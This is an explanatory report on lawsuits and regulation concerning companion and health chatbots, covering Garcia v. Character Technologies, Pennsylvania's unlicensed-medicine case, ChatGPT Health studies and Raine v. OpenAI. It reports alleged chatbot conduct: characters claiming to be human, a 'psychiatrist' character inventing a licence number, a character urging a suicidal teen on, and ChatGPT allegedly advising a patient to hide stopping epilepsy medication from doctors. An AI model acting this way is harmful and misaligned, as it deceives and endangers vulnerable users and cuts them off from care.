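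Among the donated chats in which people revealed sensitive things about themselves, 61 per cent involved emotional distress and 18 per cent suicidal thoughts. But all the participants were adults, and most of what the public knows about teenagers on Character.AI comes from lawsuits.

### Human mannerisms, therapists and age checks

The best-known of these lawsuits is Garcia v. Character Technologies. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) summarises what Megan Garcia alleged about the app's design. Characters typed hesitations such as "Uhm", and three dots appeared beside a character's name as if someone were typing. Many characters insisted, when asked, that they were real people. Some had names such as "Psychologist" or "Therapist" and claimed expertise in particular treatments. Garcia alleged that the app recommended these characters especially often.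 The app did not confirm users' ages, and until August 2024 it was rated suitable for children aged 12 and over.

A chatbot character can falsely claim to be human without anyone programming it to. A model playing a medieval queen will answer most questions as the queen would, so when a user asks whether she is real, it says yes. This helps fiction writers because repeated reminders that the character is software would interrupt the story. But someone who has begun to wonder whether the character cares about them may ask the same question sincerely, and the model will give the same answer unless its developers have trained it to make an exception.

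### The death of Sewell Setzer

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he began to use Character.AI in April 2023. According to her complaint, he talked to chatbots presented as a teacher and a "licensed CBT therapist" (cognitive behavioural therapy), but mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one based on Daenerys Targaryen. These conversations became romantic and sometimes sexual. He grew withdrawn, left his school's junior basketball team and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the character. He believed it, too, became depressed when they were apart. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media for his troubles.

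In February 2024 his parents confiscated his phone. Five days later he found it and told the Daenerys character that he could come home to her right away. The model stayed in character and urged him to do so, and he died by suicide moments later.

In October 2024, Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where both men had worked before. She also sued Google's parent company, Alphabet, but later agreed to drop it from the case. She claimed that the app was defective, that the defendants had been negligent and had failed to warn of its dangers, and that they had misled users into thinking that the characters were real people. The defendants mainly argued that the app was not a product and that the right to free speech protected its output. They did not base their defence on misuse by the user, as OpenAI did in Raine v. OpenAI.

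Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in May 2025. At that stage, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether the law would then support the claims. Conway rejected Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others proceed. She did not decide whether the app had caused the boy's death.

### Whether the app is a product

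Under strict product liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that a defect in the product caused the harm. Character Technologies argued that it provided a service rather than a product. American courts have also been reluctant to treat words and ideas as products, and have rejected such claims over violent video games and *Dungeons & Dragons*.

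Conway therefore separated the app from what the characters said in it. She drew on a Florida case against the taxi company Lyft, in which someone hit by a driver claimed that the design of Lyft's app had distracted the driver. Lyft's app counted as a product because the complaint was about its design, not any idea it conveyed. Conway likewise allowed Garcia's product claims about defects in the Character.AI app, such as the lack of age checks and of a way to report problems, but not claims based on "ideas or expressions within the app".

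Sayidali, in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, compares this to a book of sonnets, where the paper and binding are a product and the poems are not. The comparison suits age checks, which work the same way whatever the characters say. It fits human mannerisms less well, though Conway also listed them among the design choices, because users encounter them only as words. Unlike a printer who changes a binding, an engineer who makes a model warmer changes the text itself. At trial, the court would have had to decide whether a declaration of love from Daenerys was a defect in the app or an expression within it, and much of Garcia's case depended on the answer.

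### Whether the output is protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to receive speech as well as the right to speak. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could defend its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge an age limit on behalf of young men who wanted to buy beer. But the company still had to show that a chatbot's output is speech.

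The company compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that it had not explained how they were alike. Games are protected because they communicate ideas, and she doubted that the same was true of words a language model had put together. She quoted Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a company leaves its decisions about content to an AI system. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage", so the company could have raised the question again with more evidence.

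Free-speech advocates objected to the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's analysis "cursory", and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the ruling was wrong. They have a good argument from the reader's point of view. A story conveys the same ideas whether a novelist or a program wrote it, and a government that forbade chatbots to discuss an opposition party would be interfering with what people may read.

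Even if the critics are right, Garcia could have kept part of her case. A bookshop has free speech rights but is still liable if a badly fixed shelf falls on a customer. The missing reporting tool is like the shelf, while the romantic conversations are more like the books. Age checks are less clear, because they can also keep adults from material they have a right to read.

### Whether the makers owed a duty of care

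A negligence claim requires a duty of care. In Florida, people ordinarily have no duty to prevent someone else's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person, as a hospital does with a patient. Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of her son.

Conway found another basis in Florida law, which requires anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others to lessen the risk or take precautions against it, if they can control it. Garcia had alleged in detail that the defendants knew the risks. In 2021, when Shazeer and De Freitas were engineers at Google, the company had refused to release their chatbot LaMDA to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to such a program's output, as Weizenbaum had observed ELIZA's users doing more than fifty years earlier. On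 these alleged facts, Conway held that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing Character.AI.

Sayidali points out that developers can owe a duty of care without foreseeing the exact chain of events that leads to a particular teenager's death, as long as they should expect that general kind of harm from a humanlike, absorbing chatbot that children can use. She adds that Florida sets a low threshold for a duty and that courts in other states apply different tests. Even with a duty established, Garcia would still have had to prove that the defendants had breached it and that the breach had caused her son's death. Causation would have been difficult to prove because he had also been diagnosed with anxiety and a mood disorder, and the two sides could have disagreed about whether the app had caused his condition or he had turned to the app because of it.

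### Whether Google could be liable as a supplier

Google said it was an investor and service provider. A Google spokesperson quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* denied that the company had created, designed or managed the app or any component of it.

A company that supplies a part can be liable for the finished product if the part is defective, or if the supplier takes a substantial role in building it into the product and this makes the product defective. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was "invented and initially built at Google", and that Google had supplied computing services that the app needed to run. Google would not have been liable just because Character Technologies used technology similar to what Google had already made public. Conway let the component-supplier claim proceed, along with a claim that Google had knowingly helped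 Character Technologies distribute a defective product.

Sayidali thinks the reasoning could extend to other close partnerships, such as the one between Microsoft and OpenAI. It probably does not apply to ordinary cloud companies, because Conway stressed that Google had tailored its services to Character.AI's needs. Google and Character.AI were also unusually close. In August 2024 they announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders.

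### A settlement instead of a verdict

On 7 January 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) reports from the court's records that the plaintiffs withdrew the case for good on 15 October. The records do not give the terms of the settlement. Families in other states settled similar suits against the same defendants. As a result, no court finally decided whether the app was a product, whether its output was speech, whether its makers had a duty of care or whether Google was liable as a supplier. Conway's order may influence other judges, but it does not bind them. As of late October 2026, Moen had found no ruling that held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

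Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). In December it chose a buyer for the app, the brand and the models, for more than $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). In its report on the auction, The News International (2026) adds that the sale includes 21 million user accounts and that state regulators opposed it ahead of a court hearing that month. A buyer in such a sale can often avoid taking on the old company's debts. Users may therefore keep talking to the same characters after the company that would have had to answer for earlier conversations is gone.

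### What the company changed

Character Technologies first tried to make the service safer for teenagers without excluding them. In December 2024, two months after Garcia sued, it introduced a more cautious model for users under 18 and a reminder after an hour of use. It also made its notices more prominent and added a warning to characters that called themselves doctors or therapists. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November, and limit them to two hours a day until then. Teenagers could still make stories and videos with the characters. The company also began to estimate users' ages instead of relying on the date of birth they gave.

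The evidence on whether these measures worked is thin. Kentucky's attorney general has sued the company over conversations from 2025 in which characters allegedly encouraged users, some of them children, to starve or injure themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce this behaviour in October 2026 and could not. That is mildly encouraging, but a journalist's short test can't show how a character behaves after months of intimate conversation, or how easily a 15-year-old can still pass for an adult. Ending open-ended chat was still a better measure than another warning, because it removed the risky use for every teenager the company identified, whether or not they read warnings.

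### Pennsylvania and the psychiatrist called Emilie

The company's extra warnings on medical characters did not prevent another lawsuit. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May, accuses Character Technologies of practising medicine without a licence. The case centres on a character, Emilie, whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient", according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Entrepreneur magazine reports that when a state investigator posed as a patient seeking treatment for depression, Emilie claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and made up a Pennsylvania licence number.

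Garcia had to connect the app's design to her son's death. Pennsylvania's task is easier because its medical practice law allows a court to stop unlicensed practice without proof of harm. The state is asking for an order barring the company from presenting its characters as licensed professionals.

Character Technologies can argue that Emilie was fictional, that an actor who plays a surgeon on television does not practise medicine, and that viewers should not follow the advice in the script. But Emilie talked to a particular user about that user's own depression, and gave a licence number when asked for one. The licence number is the most damaging detail for the company, because people ask for one to find out whether they are dealing with a real doctor. The model gave a false answer when the user was trying to step outside the story.

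### Whether the disclaimers were enough

The company replied to Pennsylvania by pointing to its "robust disclaimers", which remind users that characters are not real people and that users should not rely on them for professional advice. This defence has some merit. Novels and films don't include such a reminder in every scene, and most adults who chat with a Targaryen queen know that she is fictional. A user who ignores a clear notice also bears some responsibility for the consequences.

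However, the notice was the same in every chat and stayed in one place on the screen, so regular users could easily stop noticing it. The character claimed to be real in the conversation itself, often in direct answer to the user's question. Both messages came from the same company's product, and a lonely teenager had an obvious reason to prefer the character's. Garcia alleged that her son, like many children his age, was not mature enough to understand that Daenerys was not real. She did not specifically allege that he believed the therapist character had a licence.

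Disclaimers also address only one of the dangers, that users will believe something false. People become attached even to characters they know are invented. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program and still wanted to be alone with it. Half the adults in Zhang and colleagues' survey described a friend, partner or similar relationship, although they had all used the service for at least a month and had presumably seen the notice many times.

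Parents saw the notices only if they looked at their child's screen. Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, which is why she also sued for failure to warn.

The disclaimers are even weaker as evidence of what the product was for. A company can't show that its product is only fiction by displaying a notice while it also offers therapist characters and one of its founders recommends the technology for lonely and depressed people. The notice shows that the company expected some users to take the characters seriously. It could have addressed this more directly by training the model to drop its role whenever a user sincerely asked whether it was human or held a medical licence. That would have made some stories less absorbing, but people who wanted only a story would have lost very little.

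## Medical advice from ChatGPT

Character Technologies told users not to rely on its characters for professional advice, and OpenAI's terms of use give a similar warning about ChatGPT. OpenAI then built a health service into ChatGPT that can read a user's medical records, though the company's rules now restrict medical advice.

### The rule on advice that requires a licence

In 2023, OpenAI stated in its usage policy that its models were not tuned to provide medical information and that nobody should use them to diagnose or treat serious conditions. From January 2024, it told developers not to provide tailored medical advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it. On 29 October 2025, OpenAI combined the rules for its products into one list, which prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The rule's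 examples were legal and medical advice.

ChatGPT answered medical questions as before, though many people took the revision to mean that it would stop. The law firm Baker Donelson told clients that ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, and described the revision as essentially an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* interpreted the clause in the same way, and quoted Brenda Leong, a lawyer who specialises in AI, as saying that people bear some responsibility for understanding that the machine is "definitely not your lawyer, your doctor, or your financial adviser".

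The October wording did not make clear who was providing the advice. Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT whether to double her dose of a blood pressure drug. The policy restricts what users may do, but here ChatGPT provides the advice. Either the rule did not apply to her, or it barred her from accepting advice that OpenAI's own product would readily give.

The version that took effect in November 2026 removes most of this doubt, because it restricts people who build or offer tools that advise others. OpenAI also added a ban on stating or implying that an AI holds professional credentials. A character like Emilie, the supposed psychiatrist in Pennsylvania's lawsuit, would break that rule if it ran on OpenAI's models. The company's summary, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), lists neither change.

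The terms of use are still stricter than the policy. OpenAI forbids users to rely on output about a person for any purpose that could materially affect that person, such as making medical decisions. Read literally, this rule would cover a man who uses ChatGPT's answer to decide whether his wife needs an ambulance.

OpenAI also hosts many of the tools that the licence rule is about. Its GPT Store offers custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, made by members of the public. Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, found 6,233 medical GPTs there in January 2026 and examined 1,500 of them, including the thousand most popular. They used an automated system to score each GPT's name, description and suggested opening questions against OpenAI's policies. By this measure, 54 per cent of the thousand most popular broke the rules, compared with 34 per cent of the 250 least used. The exact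 percentages mean little because the researchers set the cutoff by grouping the scores statistically, not by asking OpenAI what it would remove.

They also asked each GPT a medical exam question five times, and found almost no connection between a GPT's popularity and its accuracy. Choosing the medical GPT with the most conversations therefore doesn't make a patient safer. However, about 86 per cent of these GPTs had held fewer than a hundred conversations, and far more people ask ChatGPT itself.

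### How many people ask, and when

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) reported that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about healthcare, and that about a quarter of its more than 800 million regular users did so every week. Health accounted for over 5 per cent of all messages. These figures come from the company's analysis of its logs and include questions about insurance and bills as well as symptoms. Americans sent between 1.6 and 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance.

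The report mainly argues that ChatGPT fills gaps in American healthcare. Seven in ten health conversations in the United States took place outside clinic hours, which OpenAI defined as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. A clinic that keeps those hours from Monday to Friday is closed for 73 per cent of the week, so people who asked at random times would produce about the same figure. The finding shows that most people ask when they could not easily see their own doctor, but not that they wait until the clinic has closed to ask.

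OpenAI also counted more than 580,000 health messages a week from American "hospital deserts", places more than a 30-minute drive from a general hospital. Those messages are a tiny part of the billions of health messages that people send worldwide each week, so distance from a hospital can't explain most of this use. Cost, embarrassment and convenience probably explain much more of it.

The report describes two successes. Ayrin Santoso of San Francisco described her mother's sudden loss of vision to ChatGPT and got a warning that it could be a sign of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. Her mother, in Indonesia, checked her blood pressure and went to hospital, and has since recovered most of her sight in the affected eye. Rich Kaplan, who has a rare clotting disease, used ChatGPT to win an insurance appeal and to review his medicines. The review turned up risks to his kidneys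 and possible drug interactions.

### ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI announced a separate space for conversations about health in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). Users could connect their medical records, Apple Health data and fitness apps, and ask how their cholesterol was changing or what to raise at their next appointment. OpenAI kept these conversations apart from other chats and promised not to train its main models on them. It had worked with more than 260 physicians over two years, partly to decide how urgently the model should tell people to see a doctor.

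The announcement also stated that Health "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Yet in the same month OpenAI published Santoso's story, in which ChatGPT recognised a possible stroke from a description of symptoms. ChatGPT did not make a formal diagnosis, and doctors treated her mother, but a family that reads the story will learn to describe symptoms to ChatGPT and act on the answer.

In *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), published on 23 July, OpenAI reported that early users had held more than 70 per cent of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT, outside the space it had made for them. Health questions came up while they were doing other things, such as planning meals around an allergy. OpenAI therefore let ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission, and opened the feature to adults throughout the United States. By then, more than 300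 million people a week were asking it about health.

This was a sensible response to what people did, but it removed a boundary that might have reminded them what kind of help they were getting. The July announcement does not include the sentence about diagnosis and treatment. OpenAI still described Health as a support for professional care, not a replacement, and advised users to discuss medical decisions with their doctors.

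### Good answers and poor decisions

A chatbot can contain a lot of medical knowledge without helping the person who consults it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested the models' knowledge separately from their usefulness to people. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios drawn from a set of ten written by doctors, and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to get help from GPT-4o (OpenAI), Llama 3 (Meta) or Command R+ (Cohere), or to a control group that could use any source, such as a search engine. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

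| Task | Models alone, on average | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a relevant condition | 94.9% correct | Under 34.5% correct |
| Choosing the right level of care | 56.3% correct | Under 44.2% correct |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either task. The models alone were also less impressive than the first row suggests. They chose the right level of care, the decision that matters most to someone at home with chest pain, only slightly more than half the time.

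Many of the problems arose in the conversations between users and models. People left out important symptoms, as they do with doctors, but a doctor knows which questions to ask next. The models often mentioned a correct condition among several others, and users could not tell which suggestion to trust. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar terms, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

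The participants were acting out someone else's illness, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully or ask more questions. The models are also old by now, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT four days after the study appeared on 9 February 2026. The study's percentages have dated more than Bean and colleagues' finding that neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how badly real people would do. A company therefore can't use those methods alone to show that its chatbot is safe for patients.

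Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested ChatGPT Health soon after its launch and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They examined triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. The team collected 960 responses by presenting 60 clinician-written scenarios in 16 versions each, changing details such as the patient's sex or whether a relative had played down the symptoms.

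ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52 per cent of the emergencies. It recognised textbook cases such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it told some patients who had a dangerous complication of diabetes, or whose breathing was about to fail, to see a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, its advice shifted, usually towards less urgent care, when a friend or relative in the scenario had played down the symptoms. Its crisis messages for suicidal users were also erratic, and appeared less reliably when the person mentioned a specific method than when they didn't.

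These were written scenarios with no real patients, and they deliberately included many difficult cases, so the 52 per cent is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in ordinary use. The failures are still worrying, because most people know that a stroke is an emergency but need help with the less obvious cases, which ChatGPT Health handled badly.

### Newer models and evidence of benefit

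OpenAI has changed its models since then. Its paper *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that free users received in May. Physicians with unlimited time and access to the internet, but not to AI, wrote answers to typical health questions. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses, comparing these answers with those from several models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the older models and the physicians, and found that it missed warning signs or failed to ask for necessary information less often. In July, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 models did better still on a set of difficult health tasks.

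This is good evidence that current models write better medical answers than those Bean and colleagues tested. It is also relevant to one weakness they found, because a model that asks about missing symptoms relies less on patients knowing what to mention. But the panel judged the answers without tracking what people did after reading them, and GPT-4o's answers had also looked good until ordinary people had to act on them.

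OpenAI also automatically monitors real conversations for possible factual errors. It reported that the share of health responses with at least one suspected error had fallen by 71 per cent in two months, but it did not publish the share itself. If the share had been 1 per cent, for example, it would now be 0.29 per cent, or 2.9 million responses in every billion.

Some evidence of benefit comes from patients' behaviour. OpenAI's *Keeping Patients First* (2026) cites a study of more than 155,000 HIV-negative adults eligible for PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection. Patients who used a chatbot based on OpenAI's models started the medicine at three times the rate of those who did not. Their attendance at appointments was 66 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for non-users.

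People who answer messages about HIV prevention are probably more interested in it already, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the chatbot. The program also did a narrower job than ChatGPT. It gave standard information about one medicine and reminded people of their appointments, and the patients had a clinic to go to. The study supports using chatbots to bring people into care, which is different from having them decide whether a stranger needs care.

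### Intended use in the law on medical devices

If a company sold a thermometer that missed half of all fevers, regulators would take it off the market. Whether they can treat ChatGPT the same way depends on whether it is a medical device. American law defines a medical device largely by its intended use, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A flat wooden stick is a medical device if its maker sells it for holding down a patient's tongue, but not if it is sold for craft projects.

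Regulators go by the seller's intention. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, infers it mainly from the company's labels, advertisements and other statements, though it may also consider the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. European device law similarly relies on the manufacturer's labels, instructions and promotional material, and the EU's AI Act defines an AI system's purpose in much the same way.

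Under the idea of reasonably foreseeable misuse, a chair maker must plan for people who stand on the seat. Device law instead starts with what the seller claims the product is for, so the strict rules for ladders may never apply to a product sold as a chair. A company can therefore know that millions of people consult its chatbot as they would a doctor and still reasonably argue that the chatbot is not a medical device. The statement "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" supports that argument, but it can't decide the matter if the company's other statements and the product's design suggest a medical purpose.

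The rule spares search engines, encyclopaedias and kitchen scales from needing approval just because their makers know people use them to manage illnesses. It also makes the company responsible for its own promises. It works less well for a chatbot. The maker of a wooden stick has to choose a market and advertise to it, but OpenAI can describe ChatGPT as a help with everyday questions and still attract patients, because the same text box accepts any question and people learn from one another what it can do.

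OpenAI has asked for changes to these rules. In its January report, it urged the FDA to create a clearer route for consumer AI devices. It objected that the agency's usual method of assessing devices disease by disease might require evidence on every possible illness. In April, it asked the FDA to clarify when AI systems fall outside device regulation. For higher-risk systems intended for diagnosis or treatment, it proposed a review that would test representative cases, with monitoring after release.

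### Labels, functions and access to care

Data & Society, an American research institute, argues in its *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* that language models regularly function as mental health tools "regardless of how they are labeled by developers". The institute says many developers describe their products as wellness, lifestyle or companionship tools to avoid being classed as medical device makers. It thinks these descriptions no longer fit the risk when a program imitates a session with a clinician or delivers structured therapy.

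The institute adds that chatbots make other parts of device regulation harder. Regulators normally weigh a device's benefits against its risks for a defined use and monitor how it performs after release. People use chatbots through open-ended conversation and come to depend on them in ways that look very different from their use of earlier digital health products. A test of whether a chatbot correctly explains depression would not measure that dependence.

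Researchers in Dresden argue that language models with therapy-like functions should count as medical devices, with safety standards and continuous monitoring. They make this argument in one of two articles summarised in TU Dresden's *Virtual companions, real responsibility* (2025). European law requires that users be told they are talking to an AI, but the researchers think this is not enough. They want chatbots to state that they are not approved for mental health care, to stop impersonating therapists, and to recognise when someone needs a professional. They also propose a separate "Guardian Angel" program that would watch long-running conversations and warn the user if a conversation became dangerous.

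One of their recommendations, that general chatbots limit themselves to basic, non-medical information, shows how such rules could hurt people. Applied strictly, it would stop ChatGPT from telling someone awake at three in the morning that a panic attack feels frightening but usually passes. A person without a therapist might lose the only conversation available that night. OpenAI makes a broader version of this argument in its April paper, pointing out that many people turn to ChatGPT because care is far away, closed for the night or hard to navigate.

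The argument from access is persuasive when people use a chatbot to understand test results, prepare questions for a doctor or find ordinary comfort. It is weaker when they are deciding whether to go to hospital or stop a medicine, because a person without a doctor has nobody to catch the chatbot's mistakes. It also depends on the chatbot helping more than the other sources such a person could use. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, it did not, although a trial of current models might have a different result.

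A regulator could require evidence for the few functions in which an error can kill, such as triage and changes to prescribed medicines, without approving every conversation in advance. It could also ask for trials in which ordinary people use the product. OpenAI and the Dresden researchers both support monitoring after release. They disagree mainly about whether a company should be able to avoid these duties by changing how it describes its product.

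### The pastor and the engineer

Two lawsuits in California accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. Both allege events similar to those in the company's own success stories, but with bad outcomes.

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 22 July 2026, the day before the company opened Health to users across the United States. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports his claim that ChatGPT often mixed the advice with spiritual guidance. He also accuses OpenAI of putting user engagement and profit ahead of public safety. OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly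 killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

If the conversations match Winters's account, the religious language matters because a person may trust reassurance about a symptom more when it comes in the language of his faith. But a pastor who talks to ChatGPT about his faith has good reason to want answers in that language, and OpenAI trains its models to adapt to the user. Winters would still have to prove that he would have gone to a doctor sooner without ChatGPT, and that earlier treatment would have spared him the harm. OpenAI's terms may also keep his case out of court, because they send most disputes to private arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days.

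The other case concerns Bowen Wan, an Amazon software engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 27 October. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Under the schedule, she went from 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day to none. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death.

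Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT gave a dosing schedule for one named patient, which is more specific than the reassurance Winters complains of. A court may find that reassurance hard to separate from general information about symptoms. A dosing schedule is something a neurologist writes, and it is hard to describe as help with everyday questions. A company can also plan for such requests, because people often want to stop taking a medicine that has unpleasant side effects, and stopping an epilepsy drug without supervision can cause seizures. OpenAI could train its model to explain those risks, help the patient write to the prescribing doctor, and decline to set the doses.

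The parents also allege that ChatGPT advised their daughter to hide the changes from her doctors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*. If the logs confirm this, it would be the hardest part of the case for OpenAI to answer. The company defends medical conversations, in its terms and in both announcements of Health, by saying that ChatGPT supports a doctor's care and that users should take important decisions to a professional. A patient who followed the alleged advice would have hidden her decision from the doctors who could have told her it was dangerous.

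## Raine v. OpenAI and the defence that the user misused the product

OpenAI's rules discourage people from treating ChatGPT as a doctor, and the company can also cite them in court. When the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over his death, the company argued that he had broken its terms and misused the product. The case, Raine v. OpenAI, is now one of 33 lawsuits that a judge in San Francisco is handling together. As of December 2026, no jury had considered the defence.

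### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, first talked to ChatGPT about schoolwork, hobbies and current events, according to LexisNexis. Later he told it about his unhappiness and then about suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called the suit the first of its kind against the company.

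Adam Raine's parents are suing OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. According to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), the complaint alleges that GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and finally gave him specific information that he used to end his life. In October 2025 the parents amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had relaxed its rules in the year before he died, so that the model was supposed to continue conversations about self-harm that it would once have refused.

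The public has seen only part of the conversations, so it can't check the family's account of them or OpenAI's. OpenAI says the complaint quotes selected parts, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal, The Decoder reports.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said the full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it. According to the filing, Adam told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. Carrier Management, an insurance trade magazine, reports that OpenAI also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

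In a passage quoted by Futurism, OpenAI argues that, to the extent that the death had any "cause", Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" caused or contributed to it, "in whole or in part". Defence lawyers often list every argument they might need at this stage, because a defendant can lose the right to raise any it leaves out. The word "unforeseeable" therefore shows that OpenAI wanted to keep that argument available, but may not show that anyone at the company was surprised by how Adam used ChatGPT.

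Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* lists three rules that OpenAI said he had broken:

- users under 18 need a parent's or guardian's permission;
- users may not use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm;
- users may not bypass its safety measures.

OpenAI also cited a clause in which users agree not to rely on output "as a sole source of truth or factual information", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. That clause hardly fits the case, because the parents' main complaint is not that ChatGPT told their son anything false.

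The rule requiring parental permission is also a weak defence. OpenAI let teenagers open accounts without checking that a parent had agreed, and it announced parental controls only after the Raines sued. By then it was widely known that American teenagers used ChatGPT for homework. Californian law lets minors cancel most contracts, and a minor's heirs can do so if the minor has died. Even an adult's agreement would have limited effect, because California's courts have refused since the 1960s to let manufacturers use a contract clause to escape strict liability for injuries.

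The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". He is right if the model behaved as the complaint describes, which the parents must prove. The rule against bypassing safeguards needs separate consideration, because it concerns something Adam allegedly did to change the model's behaviour.

### Section 230

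OpenAI also invoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a member of a gardening forum libels a neighbour in a post, the neighbour can sue the member but usually not the forum. Without this protection, a site with millions of posts might have to check each one before publishing it, or close its comment section.

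Section 230 is a difficult defence for OpenAI because no other person wrote ChatGPT's replies. The law counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. OpenAI trained the model and runs it, so it seems at least partly responsible for what the model produces. The company could reply that the model learned from text that other people wrote and answers prompts that users write. That argument is reasonable when a chatbot repeats a passage that a user has pasted in, but much less so when it composes advice for one person. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he did not think Section 230 was the right framework for AI.

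California courts have recently read Section 230 narrowly even for companies whose users write the content. In November 2025 a state judge again refused to let it shield social media companies from claims that their platforms harm young people's mental health, and sent three cases to trial (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). In February 2026 another judge tentatively ruled that TikTok must face the state's claims about addictive features, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). Both sets of plaintiffs attacked the design of the platforms rather than particular posts, as the Raines do when they complain about the way GPT-4o encouraged dependence. Neither ruling binds the judge in their case, but OpenAI would need to explain why it deserves more protection than a company that only passes on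 other people's videos.

### Design defects and warnings

As the Character.AI case showed, strict liability requires a defect in the product but not proof of carelessness. If one car leaves the factory with a bolt missing, it has a manufacturing defect. The Raines complain about something every user of GPT-4o received, so their product claims concern the model's design and warnings.

California's standard jury instructions give two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer expectation test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would have expected when someone "used or misused" it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, the plaintiff must first show that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious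 and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what disadvantages it would have had.

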